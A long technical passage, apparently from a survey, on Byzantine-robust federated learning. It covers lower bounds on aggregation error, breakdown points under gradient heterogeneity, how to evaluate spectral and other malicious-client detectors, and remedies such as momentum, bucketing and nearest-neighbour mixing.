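The same setup could test Mishra's rule. σ²f² is 0.2 and 0.3 at variances of 20 and 30 with 10% attackers, and at variances of 1.25 and 1.875 with 40% attackers. If the rule is right, detection should stop working somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3 in both cases, whether the attackers' shift is small or large.

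Testing the threshold on uneven data would require a second series of experiments, because tests with independent noise alone cannot show when differences among honest clients determine the top direction. In this series, the experimenter would measure λ₁ on honest clients and vary the attackers' shift around √(λ₁/ε).

A sharp drop in these tests would be a limit only on detection from the spectrum, and other methods might still find the attack. For example, a shift of 5s is too small to produce a separate eigenvalue in any of the three cases with 50 clients. But the noise along any single direction has a standard deviation of only s, so a server that knew the direction of the attack would easily find most of the attackers.

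## What no detector can settle from updates alone

A server that knew the direction of an attack could detect attackers whose updates are too weak to show in the spectrum, but only if no honest clients sent similar updates. When an honest minority would send exactly the same updates as attackers, the server still has to produce a model, and a short argument shows how large that model's error can be.

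### Two federations with the same updates

Suppose that, of 100 clients, eighty honest ones send the number 0 and the other twenty send a > 0. The right average is 0.2a if the twenty are honest hospitals with a different scanner, and 0 if they are Byzantine. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so it computes the same result, m. Its error is |m − 0.2a| in the honest case and |m| in the attacked one. These errors add up to at least 0.2a, so one of them must be at least 0.1a. For any attacker fraction ε, the larger error is at least εa/2. Choosing m at random does not help, because the expected errors also add up to at least εa.

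The spread of honest updates limits how large a can be, since ζ² = ε(1 − ε)a² when every client is honest. With ε = 0.2 and ζ² = 1, a is 2.5, and the correct average is 0.5 in one case and 0 in the other. The best compromise is 0.25, so the worst-case squared error is at least 0.0625. In general, it is at least εζ²/(4(1 − ε)).

The covariance matrix has only one non-zero eigenvalue, equal to 1, in both federations. If a detector flags a share q of the twenty clients, its detection rate is q in the attacked federation and its false positive rate is 0.2q in the honest one. A detector that catches all twenty attackers in the first would also exclude all twenty hospitals in the second.

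Karimireddy and colleagues used this argument to prove that training has an unavoidable error of order εζ². In their construction, the majority's loss for a model x is μx²/2, where μ sets the curvature, and the minority's is μx²/2 − (ζ/√ε)x. The two gradients differ by ζ/√ε at every x, so the groups never come to agree. Whatever model the algorithm returns, the squared gradient of the correct loss is at least εζ²/4 in one of the two cases. That is 0.05 in the example, slightly below 0.0625 because their minority is at 2.24 instead of 2.5. (The excess loss is at least εζ²/(8μ). The paper prints 4 in place of 8.)

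Under the theorem, the server cannot tell the two cases apart by requesting more gradients, training for longer or using larger batches, because the Byzantine clients answer every request as honest hospitals with that scanner would. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) likewise treats Byzantine clients as indistinguishable from honest ones with outlying losses.

### When the server knows the number of attackers

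Given the number of Byzantine clients, a server could tell these two federations apart, since one has none and the other has twenty. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) uses a construction with the same number of attackers in both cases. In a simple version, twenty clients again send a and eighty send 0, but the twenty Byzantine clients are either those that send a or twenty of those that send 0.

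Suppose 20 of 100 clients are attackers, and the server receives the value a from 20 clients and 0 from the other 80. If the attackers are the 20 that sent a, the correct average of the honest updates is 0. If the attackers are among the 80, the correct average is a/4. Honest updates with a standard deviation of 1 allow a = 2.31, which makes this second average 0.577. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any estimate it makes has a squared error of at least 0.083 in one of them. For f attackers among n clients, when the honest updates have standard deviation ζ, this minimum is ζ²f/(4(n − 2f)).

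Many robust rules guarantee a squared error of at most some multiple of the honest spread, and this guarantee raises their minimum error. When the twenty that send a are Byzantine, all the honest updates are 0 and their spread is zero, so such a rule must return exactly 0. In the other case, its squared error is therefore 0.577², or 0.333, times the honest spread. Bareilles and colleagues give this ratio, f/(n − 2f), as the minimum for any rule.

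In these examples, all the honest spread lies along one line, so ζ² equals λ₁. If a federation has a spread ζ² of 100 but a known λ₁ of 1, an honest minority cannot be farther out than in the example, so this argument still gives a minimum of 0.083, not 8.3. The 2025 filter of Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan guarantees at most 2.7λ₁ with 20% attackers, which is eight times the 0.333λ₁ that any rule with this kind of guarantee must allow. For small ε, the minimum is proportional to ελ₁, as is the square of the largest change that attackers can hide from the top eigenvector. A better detector could therefore reduce the constant but not the dependence on ε and λ₁.

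### Disagreement that grows with the gradient

The bound so far assumes that a single ζ² limits the spread among honest clients for every model the server might send out. Even simple problems can violate this assumption. In an example from Allouah and colleagues, two clients fit a single number θ by least squares. One client's gradient is θ and the other's is always 0, so their average squared distance from the mean is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ moves away from 0.

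They therefore use a condition called (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, which allows disagreement to grow with the size of the gradient:

the average over honest clients of ‖gᵢ − g‖² ≤ G² + B²‖g‖².

Here gᵢ is the gradient on all of client i's data, and g is the mean of these gradients over honest clients. G² is the most disagreement the condition allows when g is zero, as it is at the best model. B controls how much more it allows as g grows. In the example with two clients, ‖g‖² is also θ²/4, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

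Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a finite error under this condition unless

ε < 1/(2 + B²).

This limit, called the breakdown point, is one half for B = 0, one third for B = 1 and one sixth for B = 2. With 100 clients, that means at most 33 attackers for B = 1 and 16 for B = 2.

An example with thirty clients shows why the limit is one third when B = 1. Ten clients pull the model towards one point, ten pull it towards another, and ten send 0. One of the first two groups is Byzantine. Either way, ten honest clients send some gradient s and the other ten send 0. Their mean g is s/2, and their average squared distance from it is ‖s‖²/4, which equals ‖g‖². The condition therefore holds with B = 1 wherever the two points are. The server cannot determine which point is right, and because the points can be any distance apart, its error has no upper limit.

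With nine clients in each pulling group and twelve without a preference, the honest disagreement would be 12/9 = 1.33 times ‖g‖², more than B = 1 and G = 0 allow. The twelve would need some pull of their own to satisfy the condition, which would limit how far apart the two points can be.

Below the breakdown point, the squared gradient at the final model is at least G²/4 times f/(n − (2 + B²)f) in the worst case. The table gives this minimum for G² = 1.

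| Attacker fraction ε | B = 0 | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.063 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.125 | no finite guarantee |
| 0.3 | 0.188 | 0.75 | no finite guarantee |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | no finite guarantee | no finite guarantee |

An operator with audited members could estimate G and B by comparing the honest spread with ‖g‖² over several rounds, computing gradients on each member's full data to avoid sampling noise. A spread of 3 when ‖g‖² is 1 and a spread of 6 when it is 4 would suggest B = 1 and G² = 2. But if ‖g‖² never exceeds 4, then B = 0 and G² = 6 also satisfy the condition. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that a larger G² can replace some of B² over a limited range of models. A federation with B = 1 therefore need not fail suddenly when a 34th client turns Byzantine. When more than one third of clients are Byzantine, no error limit holds for every model, but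 attackers would have to move the model a long way to make the error very large.

### Bounds for a given aggregation rule

Newer results describe a robust rule by a coefficient κ, the largest possible ratio of its squared error to the honest spread. (This is unrelated to the κ² in Data and Diggavi's bound.) Allouah and colleagues proved that gradient descent with such a rule eventually reaches an average squared gradient of at most

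κG²/(1 − κB²),

provided that κB² is below 1. With the smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), this is four times their lower bound and has the same breakdown point.

No rule was known to reach the smallest possible κ when this theory was published. With 20% attackers, that minimum is 0.33, while the proven value for the trimmed mean is 2.7. Its guarantee therefore applies only when B is below 0.61, and the impossibility result begins at B = 1.73. Between these values, the theory neither guarantees that the trimmed mean works nor rules out a better method.

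This gap also makes their experiment on MNIST harder to interpret. Ten honest clients each held a single digit, and up to nine attackers sent reversed gradients. The server averaged each update with its nearest neighbours and then applied one of four standard rules. All four failed once more than a quarter of the clients were attackers. A breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to B = 1.41, so the failure may come from the fundamental limit or from weaknesses in the rules.

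*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) divides the final error into an optimisation part, which more computation can reduce to zero, and a Byzantine part, which never disappears. For a fixed limit ζ² on the honest spread, it proves that the Byzantine part, measured as the length of the gradient, is at least of order √κ·ζ.

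A particular rule with a given κ may have a smaller error than this on a particular federation. Shi and colleagues consider the worst rule with that κ, whereas Karimireddy and colleagues' bound applies even to the best rule the server could choose. An operator who knows only a rule's κ cannot guarantee an error of smaller order than √κ·ζ.

Sampling noise affects only the optimisation part, but reducing it can take a lot of computation. For losses with a single, bowl-shaped minimum, each honest client may need to compute at least on the order of κσ²/τ² gradients to bring the optimisation error down to τ, where σ² bounds the noise in one gradient. Without attackers, the corresponding term is σ²/(nτ²), where n is the number of clients, so doubling n halves the work for each client. A robust rule can lose this benefit because its error depends on how much individual updates vary, which does not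 fall when more clients join.

In April 2026, Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, extended the theory to noisy gradients under (G, B)-dissimilarity. When clients send ordinary gradients, the squared gradient stays at a level of order

κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²).

Both the noise term (σ²) and the heterogeneity term (G²) are unavoidable for the worst rule with a given κ. The proof uses a rule that makes the largest error κ permits in every round, and these errors steadily push the model off course. With momentum, where each client sends a running average of its gradients, the σ² term disappears in the long run but the G² term remains. Momentum can therefore reduce the noise that hides attackers in the spectrum.

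Ruan and colleagues tested this by training a small network on MNIST with 17 clients and four robust rules. With no attackers, α = 0.1 and batches of 64, momentum made almost no difference, and the robust rules did noticeably worse than plain averaging. With α = 10 and batches of one example, momentum brought the results close to plain averaging. With four attackers among the clients, α = 0.1 and batches of one example, momentum helped against all three attacks, but the model was still worse than one trained on an average of only the honest updates.

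### Model error, detection and worst cases

All these theorems limit the accuracy of the trained model, not the detection rate. If the twenty clients in the first example send 0.1 instead of 2.5, the server still cannot tell whether they are honest or Byzantine, but returning 0.01 gives an error of only 0.01 in either case.

Robust rules can also reduce accuracy more than the attackers they fail to identify. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on MNIST with 25 clients, five of which copied the updates of one honest client. When clients held different digits, plain averaging still reached 92.7% accuracy, against 78.9% for the geometric median, 64.3% for the coordinate-wise median and 37.3% for Krum. When clients had similar data, every method reached at least 90%. The copies gave one client too much influence, but the robust rules lost far more accuracy because they neglected the other honest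 clients. Checking for near-identical updates would expose exact copies, but not attackers who varied their copies with the same noise as that client's own updates.

The worst case also requires an unusual federation. The honest minority must be about as large as the largest group of attackers the server allows for, and its members must agree with each other and disagree with everyone else throughout training. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach the best model despite attackers if G = 0, meaning that a single model minimises every honest client's loss. They expect sufficiently large neural networks to meet this condition. Honest gradients then all shrink towards zero, so an attacker whose updates don't shrink becomes easier to detect late in training. But the proof also requires B² to be below 1/(60cε), where c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. For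 c = 1 and ε = 0.2, B must be below 0.29. G also cannot be zero if two hospitals label identical scans differently, since no model can agree with both.

Estimates of B can make the limit look stricter than it is. For convex problems such as least squares, Allouah and colleagues show that B² = 2L/μ − 1 always satisfies the condition, where L is the steepest curvature of any client's loss and μ is, roughly, the flattest curvature of the average loss. With this formula, the breakdown point is above 30% only if L/μ is below 1.17, which is impossible when each client holds one data point and the points lie in different directions. Yet they trained a regression model successfully with seven honest clients holding one point each and three attackers, under four kinds of attack. The formula gives a safe value of B, but a larger one than necessary, and those attacks may not have been the worst possible.

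*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) tracks how disagreement among honest clients changes during training instead of relying only on a worst-case limit. Its convergence bound for regression covers attacker fractions below one half, which suggests that the lower breakdown point may not apply to every regression problem.

### Information that would break the tie

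When Byzantine clients send updates that look like those of honest clients with unusual data, rearranging the updates cannot tell them apart, so the server needs information from outside the updates. For example, averaging updates in small random groups makes honest inputs more alike but can multiply the attacker fraction by the group size, as *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) notes.

Knowing the exact number of attackers is not enough, as the example with twenty attackers in both cases shows, but it allows a better guarantee. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, studied rules designed to tolerate f̂ attackers when the true number is f. If f̂ is at least f, κ cannot be lower than f̂/(n − f − f̂). With 100 clients and 10 attackers, the minimum is 0.125 for a rule designed for 10 and 0.8 for one designed for 40. If f̂ is too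 low, the error may be unbounded. For instance, if eleven attackers send extremely high values, a trimmed mean that discards the ten highest and ten lowest values keeps one of them.

A small upper limit on the number of attackers helps much more. If identity checks guarantee that at most five of the 100 clients are Byzantine, and twenty send 2.5, then at least fifteen of those twenty are honest and the right average is between 0.39 and 0.53. The server can choose the midpoint, which limits its squared error to 0.0043, compared with 0.0625 in the original example.

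Auditing one of the twenty clients would prove that an honest client can send 2.5, but not that the other nineteen are honest. If up to twenty clients may be Byzantine, the right average could still be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.63. The server also needs evidence of how many clients should send 2.5. If equipment records confirm that all twenty hospitals use the same unusual scanner, and other differences between hospitals are small, the audited update shows roughly what each of them should send. A Byzantine hospital among them does little harm as long as it sends that update.

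Clean data on the server, which Ruan and colleagues exclude from their framework, can play the same role only if it includes the minority's kind of data. If the server had scans only from the common machine, the twenty updates would disagree with its own gradient whether they came from attackers or honest hospitals.

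## Testing a detector before relying on it

To learn how a detector will behave in a particular federation, an operator has to test it in a simulation with known attackers, because nobody can check in real use which flags were right. The simulation must also resemble the real federation, since a detector can work perfectly on one dataset and fail completely on another.

### A grid of test runs

The test should vary heterogeneity and the attacker fraction together, since the smallest shift that turns the top direction towards the attackers, √(λ₁/ε), depends on both. A reasonable grid uses α = 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 10, and ε = 0, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The runs with no attackers show how much the detector harms training in ordinary use. With three kinds of attack, each α needs 16 settings, so ten repeats of the whole grid take 640 runs per method and dataset. That is feasible for small models.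 *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) reports 870 main runs with a 2,319-weight model that classifies network traffic at ten simulated oilfield sites.

The operator should also record λ₁ among the honest clients in each setting, to compare it with the predicted limit and the real federation.

At least two of the datasets should have natural client splits, such as FEMNIST's writers or StackOverflow's users. Khan and colleagues showed why when they tested FLDetector, which predicts each client's update from its earlier ones and flags clients that depart from the prediction. It made no errors on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, even after they added noise to the images or labels, but it missed every attacker on FEMNIST.

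Each repeat should use a new random seed, which fixes the data split, the choice of attackers and the model's starting weights. All methods should run on the same seeds, so that differences between them are not due to chance in the setup. In Aljumaily and colleagues' tests, a backdoor succeeded against Multi-Krum 40.1% of the time on average, but almost always in some runs and almost never in the others. A single run would have suggested either complete protection or none. They write that the ten runs split evenly, although the average and its confidence interval fit four successes and six failures. They also set one of their own thresholds using one of the ten test seeds, and recommend separate seeds for this in future.

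The baselines should include plain averaging, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, which had the best overall accuracy in the SpectralKrum comparison. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, argue that strengthening the trimmed mean and median works better than inventing more complex rules. They also require a defence to match plain averaging when there are no attackers. A simulation can also average only the honest updates as a baseline, to show how much accuracy a perfect detector would recover.

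### Why accuracy cannot show that detection worked

The test should report the detection rate, false positive rate and final accuracy for every setting. *SecureFed* (2025) describes a detector that combines principal components with a check on synthetic data. Without the synthetic data, its detection rate fell from 75% to 38.25%, but the model's accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 88.54%.

Accuracy can even be higher when detection fails. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, tested FLDetector on STL-10, a set of small photographs, with 30% attackers using a mixture of two attacks. It flagged nobody, and the model reached 50% accuracy. With no attackers it reached 45%, perhaps because FLDetector then flagged 41% of the honest clients. (The paper's columns for false positives and false negatives appear to be swapped. The rates agree with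 its detection accuracy only when exchanged.)

A defence may also protect the model without identifying any attackers. Aljumaily and colleagues limited the length of each update and rejected those pointing too far away from an update computed on clean data. When 30% of sites were attackers who stayed just inside these limits, the server never rejected them. The model still reached a macro-F1 of 0.571, or 0.641 with clipping, compared with 0.046 under plain averaging. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives every traffic class equal weight. When attackers instead trained on wrong labels, the server rejected 90% of their updates, but plain averaging lost only 0.033 in macro-F1, so there was little damage to prevent.

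The share of clients classified correctly is also a misleading measure. If 20% of clients are Byzantine, a detector that flags nobody is right about 80% of them. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and Aghapour (2026), in *TinyGuard*, report a "detection precision" of 0.80 to 0.81 with 20% attackers at α = 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, and cite it as evidence that detection withstands heterogeneity. They do not define the measure. Precision usually means the share of flagged clients that are Byzantine, but this figure nearly equals the share of clients that are honest. It also barely changed when they made the threshold four times as loose. A detector that removed almost nobody could produce the same figure. As α fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the model's accuracy fell from 67.8% to 30.6%. Mahdavi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training on skewed data. Runs without attackers at each α could confirm this.

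### False positives among unusual clients

An overall false positive rate can hide large differences between honest clients. To measure how unusual each site was, Aljumaily and colleagues added up the absolute differences between its share of each traffic class and the share in the server's clean data, then halved the total. They compared the most typical third of sites with the least typical third in runs with no attackers.

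| Method | Honest updates rejected | Rejected, typical sites | Rejected, unusual sites | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 30.0% | 6.5% | 59.3% | 0.690 |
| Tight length limit | 43.5% | 17.6% | 66.3% | 0.688 |
| Loose length limit | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.708 |

Multi-Krum rejected unusual sites about nine times as often as typical ones, yet its model scored only 0.018 below the model trained with the loose limit. The excluded sites often have examples that the others lack. A test should therefore also report accuracy for each class and each client.

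The false positive rate can also change during training. A stricter check on direction rejected 16.5% of honest updates over all of training but 32% to 33% in rounds 20 to 30, so a test that stops early may miss most of the false positives.

Class mix did not explain which clients the server kept rejecting in the FedMAST tests, so an operator should also break false positives down by amount of data, type of device, and distance from the honest mean. According to *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), a falsely flagged client can lose its reputation, its place in later training, and any payment for taking part. An operator may therefore accept a few missed attackers, if they do little harm, to avoid excluding an honest hospital.

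Many detectors treat the densest group of updates as honest, but when data is uneven across clients, that group may not be centred on the mean of the honest updates. In *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 honest clients and plotted their updates in six randomly chosen rounds. In each round, a dense group of honest updates lay to one side of the mean. They call this gradient skew and found it on other datasets too. Their evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots made with a method that does not preserve large distances, so it does not show how far the group was from the mean.

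A detector that keeps only the dense group then returns a biased average even when nobody is attacking. Testers can measure this error as the distance between the average of the accepted updates and the average of all honest updates.

### Flags over many rounds

A low false positive rate per round can add up to a high one over a whole training run. Suppose an honest client has a 2% chance of being flagged in each round, the rate Mishra reports for Spectral Sentinel. If rounds are independent, its chance of being flagged at least once in 100 rounds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A server that permanently removed every flagged client would lose most of its honest clients.

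Keeping that chance to 5% would require a false-flag rate of about 0.05% per round. A rate that low is hard to measure, since 80 honest clients would produce only about four false flags in 100 rounds. Dou and colleagues instead ignore a flagged client only for that round. A server could also wait for several flags before removing a client. With a false-flag rate of 2% per round, about 1.5% of honest clients would collect six or more flags in 100 rounds, while an attacker flagged in only a fifth of rounds would almost certainly reach six.

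These figures hold only if errors are independent across rounds, but errors caused by a client's data tend to repeat. If a detector flags the same two of 100 honest clients in every round, its false positive rate is also 2%, but those two clients never contribute. The test should therefore report how many flags each honest client received.

A test report should also specify whether a false positive rate is the share of honest clients flagged or the share of rounds in which at least one is flagged. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) includes a check on clients' response times whose false positive rate reached tens of percent with 50 clients. The paper attributes this to more clients providing more chances for an innocent delay, which would raise the per-round rate but not the per-client rate.

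Another approach sets the false alarm rate for the entire run. *Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) tests this in simulations with ten clients and 500 steps, in which half the clients' parameters shift midway. With no shift, the method raised an alarm in 4.6% of runs. It detected a shift of 0.5 in 17.2% of runs and a shift of 1 in 96.6%. For the larger shift, the alarm came an average of about 160 steps after the attack began. The alarm shows that an attack has started and roughly when, but the server needs another method to find the attackers.

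### Choosing the assumed number of attackers

DnC, Krum and the trimmed mean all require a guess, f̂, at the number of attackers, f. Chen and colleagues proved that guessing too low can leave a rule's error unbounded, while guessing too high raises the minimum worst-case squared error, which is f̂/(n − f − f̂) times the spread of the honest updates. They also constructed a rule whose error is at most 84 times this minimum, so the added error from guessing too high is bounded. The trained model's error follows the same pattern.

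The drawback remains when nobody is attacking, because the rule must still ignore an honest minority whose updates differ from the rest. For 100 honest clients, the minimum is 0.11 for f̂ = 10, 0.25 for f̂ = 20 and 0.67 for f̂ = 40. The trimmed mean's worst case equals this minimum. Multi-Krum's 30% rejection rate in the oilfield tests has a similar cause, since Aljumaily and colleagues configured it for three attackers among ten sites.

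The operator should therefore set f̂ to an upper limit rather than a best guess, then look for evidence that justifies lowering it. Identity checks can provide such evidence, and so can an estimate of how many devices an attacker would need to control. Khan and colleagues point out that 20% of StackOverflow's roughly 300,000 clients would be 60,000 devices, which they consider impractical to control. When fewer than 5% of clients were malicious, the attack they tested had no effect even on plain averaging.

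If the server samples clients, the limit on attackers per round, f̂, has to allow for rounds that draw more attackers than average. With 20 attackers among 100 clients and samples of ten, f̂ = 3 would be too low in about 11% of rounds, and f̂ = 4 in 2.5%. Rules that require attackers to be a minority can't use f̂ = 5, because that is half the sample.

Larger samples make this easier. If the server samples 50 of the 100 clients, f̂ = 14 is too low in only about 1% of rounds. That is 28% of the sample, compared with 40% when f̂ is 4 out of ten. The test grid should include wrong values of f̂ as well as the true one, for instance 10 and 30 as well as 20 when the true number is 20, because the operator will rarely guess correctly.

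### Common faults in published evaluations

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences for federated learning and found six recurring faults:

- About 30% tested only on MNIST. An attack by 20% of clients lowered accuracy with the trimmed mean by less than 1% on MNIST under FedAvg, but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10.
- About 50% used IID data.
- About 40% trained with FedSGD, which learns slowly and gives attackers more rounds to do damage. In the original tests of FedRecover on MNIST, an attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of FedSGD. With 50 rounds of FedAvg, Khan and colleagues saw a drop only from 98% to 96%.
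- Only 24% tested a cross-device system.
- About 40% used simple attacks, such as random noise or wrong labels.
- Only 4% reported results for individual clients.

Testing a defence on MNIST, on IID data or against simple attacks makes it look stronger than it is, while slow training exaggerates the damage it has to prevent.

Simple attacks may be the most serious problem for a detector. Khan and colleagues designed an attack specifically against FLDetector and tested it on MNIST with 20% of clients malicious. The detector missed every attacker under both training methods, and under FedSGD it also flagged 45% of honest clients.

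They also show that overall accuracy can hide harm to rare classes. They removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 images from every class but one, then trained with the trimmed mean. Overall accuracy was 68%, but the average accuracy per class was only 52%. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48% and the average per class was 27%.

### What published sweeps show

Dou and colleagues compared nine detectors on CIFAR-10, varying the attacker fraction and the heterogeneity one at a time. None of the nine uses the spectrum of the covariance matrix. The table gives the percentage of clients that three of the detectors classified correctly under an attack designed against the trimmed mean. FLAME looks for clusters of similar updates, and SafeFL-CL, which Dou and colleagues developed, groups clients by their models' errors on synthetic data. The second column, which is not in the paper, gives the percentage that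 would be classified correctly if no clients were flagged.

| Attackers | Flagging nobody | FLAME | FLDetector | SafeFL-CL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 57 | 65 | 100 |
| 10% | 90 | 62 | 96 | 99 |
| 20% | 80 | 73 | 95 | 100 |
| 30% | 70 | 78 | 96 | 100 |
| 40% | 60 | 81 | 94 | 97 |

FLAME flagged 43 of 100 clients when none were malicious and about 47 when 30 were. It seems to improve as attackers become more common because more of its flags happened to fall on attackers, but it does better than flagging nobody only when at least 30% of clients are malicious. FLDetector was stable under this attack, but when attackers sent oversized updates, its result fell from 100% with 30% attackers to 75% with 40%.

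The heterogeneity results are harder to explain. Dou and colleagues divided the clients into ten groups, one per class, and sent a share q of each class's images to its own group. The data are IID at q = 0.1 and highly skewed at q = 0.9. Detection was more accurate at q = 0.9 than at q = 0.1 in 23 of the 27 combinations of nine detectors and three attacks. Even FLDetector, which they describe as having difficulty with heterogeneous data, improved from 89% to 100% under the attack in the table.

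One possible cause is that Dou and colleagues made the first 30% of clients malicious. If they also numbered clients by group, the attackers would have come from only three classes, and detectors might have recognised the classes instead of the attack. Choosing attackers at random would rule this out. The results may also contain copying errors, since both versions of SafeFL have identical figures for five attacker fractions and for five numbers of clients under the oversized-update attack.

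This kind of split is also easier for a defence than a Dirichlet split, because clients in the same group have nearly the same mix of classes. Khan and colleagues compared the two on Fashion-MNIST, using the trimmed mean under the same attack. Accuracy fell from 84% to 75% as q rose from 0.1 to 0.9 in the grouped split, and from 80% to 59% as α fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in the Dirichlet split.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) comes closer to a full grid, reporting precision and recall (the detection rate) for attacker fractions from 10% to 40% at q = 0.6 and q = 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Recall was consistently high. However, both values of q produce strongly skewed data and every setting includes attackers, so the results cannot show how much heterogeneity weakens detection or how many clients the method flags when all are honest.

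Khan and colleagues also varied the attacker fraction in their attack on FLDetector. On CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, raising the fraction from 5% to 20% lowered the detection rate from 100% to 67% and raised the false positive rate from 21% to 35%. With FedAvg, the detector caught no attackers at 5% and a third of them at 20%, so whether detection improved or worsened with more attackers depended on how the clients trained.

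There is less evidence for spectral detectors. Mishra varied the attacker fraction but not α in the detection table, Tripathi and colleagues tested SpectralKrum only at α = 0.1, and the FedMAST tests cover α from 0.3 to 0.7. No published sweep appears to vary α and ε together for a spectral detector and report its detection rate, false positive rate and final accuracy. An operator therefore has to run the grid to find the α at which such a detector stops working.

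## What to do when the spectrum no longer separates clients

When tests show that a detector fails on data as uneven as the federation's own, the operator still has to combine the updates. The least demanding remedies change only how clients or the server process the updates. Others require the operator to give up on identifying attackers, to collect data on the server, or to train a different kind of model.

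### Reducing noise before scoring

Larger batches and momentum require only more computation or memory on each client. A client using momentum might send 0.9 times its previous message plus 0.1 times its new gradient. If the model changes slowly, this reduces the variance of the sampling noise to (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9), or 1/19, of its original value, the same reduction as from a batch 19 times larger.

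In the earlier example with 50 clients, 10,000 weights and 20% attackers, momentum would lower the smallest shift visible above the noise from 9.4s to about 2.2s. But it would not lower the limit of about 16s that applied when honest clients' data also differed.

Ergisi and colleagues saw the same contrast in model accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them attackers. On IID data, momentum and ten local training steps raised the worst-case accuracy of four robust rules from 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, to about 80%. At α = 0.1, the same changes raised it to only 11–19%.

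Momentum also depends on regular participation, because a phone that takes part once in a hundred rounds would mostly send gradients computed on outdated models.

### Averaging random groups

Bucketing is also meant to reduce the differences between updates that are due to the clients' data. The server divides the clients into random groups (buckets), averages the updates in each, and passes the averages to a robust aggregation rule.

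Suppose 20 of 100 clients are attackers and the server uses buckets of two. The variance between honest buckets is about half the variance between honest clients. But on average 18 of the 50 buckets contain an attacker, and in the worst case 20 do, so the share of contaminated inputs rises from 20% to about 36% and can reach 40%. With buckets of three, it could exceed half. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore choose the bucket size by dividing the largest contaminated share the aggregation rule can tolerate by the attackers' share, ε, and rounding down.

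Bucketing helps rules that would otherwise favour one typical client. In Karimireddy and colleagues' MNIST test with rare digits and no attackers, buckets of two raised the coordinate-wise median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6% and the geometric median's from 82.6% to 97.3%. In their test with copied updates, the geometric median improved from 78.9% to 91.2%, but Krum improved only from 37.3% to 53.2%. Plain averaging still did better than all three in both tests.

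Bucketing updates into random pairs and averaging each pair does not help a spectral detector. The averaging halves the variance in every direction, including the attackers' direction, so on average the eigenvalues keep their order and the top eigenvector stays the same. It also leaves the server with half as many inputs, which raises the smallest shift detectable above the noise by about 19%. Even if a detector flagged exactly the buckets containing attackers, it would also exclude about 16 of the 80 honest clients.

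### Averaging nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. The server then applies a robust rule to the mixed updates. If the server has already computed K for the spectrum, it can calculate the squared distance between updates i and j as n(Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ).

Mixing works well in the first ten-client round, where honest clients sent (1, 0) or (−1, 0) and two attackers sent (0, 3). The eight updates nearest to any honest client's update, including its own, are the eight honest ones. Averaging them gives every honest client a mixed update of (0, 0), the honest mean. Only the attackers' two mixed updates differ, so the median of all ten would still be (0, 0).

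In the second round, honest clients sent (2, 0) or (−2, 0). Each honest update is now 4 away from the opposite honest group but only 3.6 from the attackers' updates. Its eight nearest updates are therefore the four from its own group, the two from the attackers and two from the opposite group, which average (0.5, 0.75) or (−0.5, 0.75). The attackers' mixed updates also have a second coordinate of 0.75. Because that coordinate is the same in every mixed update, the spectrum no longer shows the attack, even though the attack has shifted them all by 0.75. Plain averaging would have been off by only 0.6.

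Mixing can therefore backfire when honest clients are farther from each other than from the attackers. In real updates on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, Ergisi and colleagues found that one attacker's update was closer to an honest client's update than another honest client's was.

*Fixing by Mixing*, which introduced the method, proves that applying it to a rule with robustness coefficient κ gives a new coefficient of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). For a rule with κ = 4 and 100 clients, this bound is 2.1 with 5 attackers, which guarantees an improvement, but 10 with 20 attackers, which does not. The experimental results were more encouraging than the bound. The experiments used MNIST at α = 0.1 with 17 clients, four of them attackers. The table gives the lowest accuracy across five attacks, using the highest accuracy reached in each training run.

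| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Accuracy without attackers was 98.0%, so even the best combination lost 19 percentage points. Bucketing made the geometric median worse. According to the paper, bucketing's weakness is that its random groups reduce variance only on average, so an unlucky grouping can leave an aggregation rule very vulnerable to attackers.

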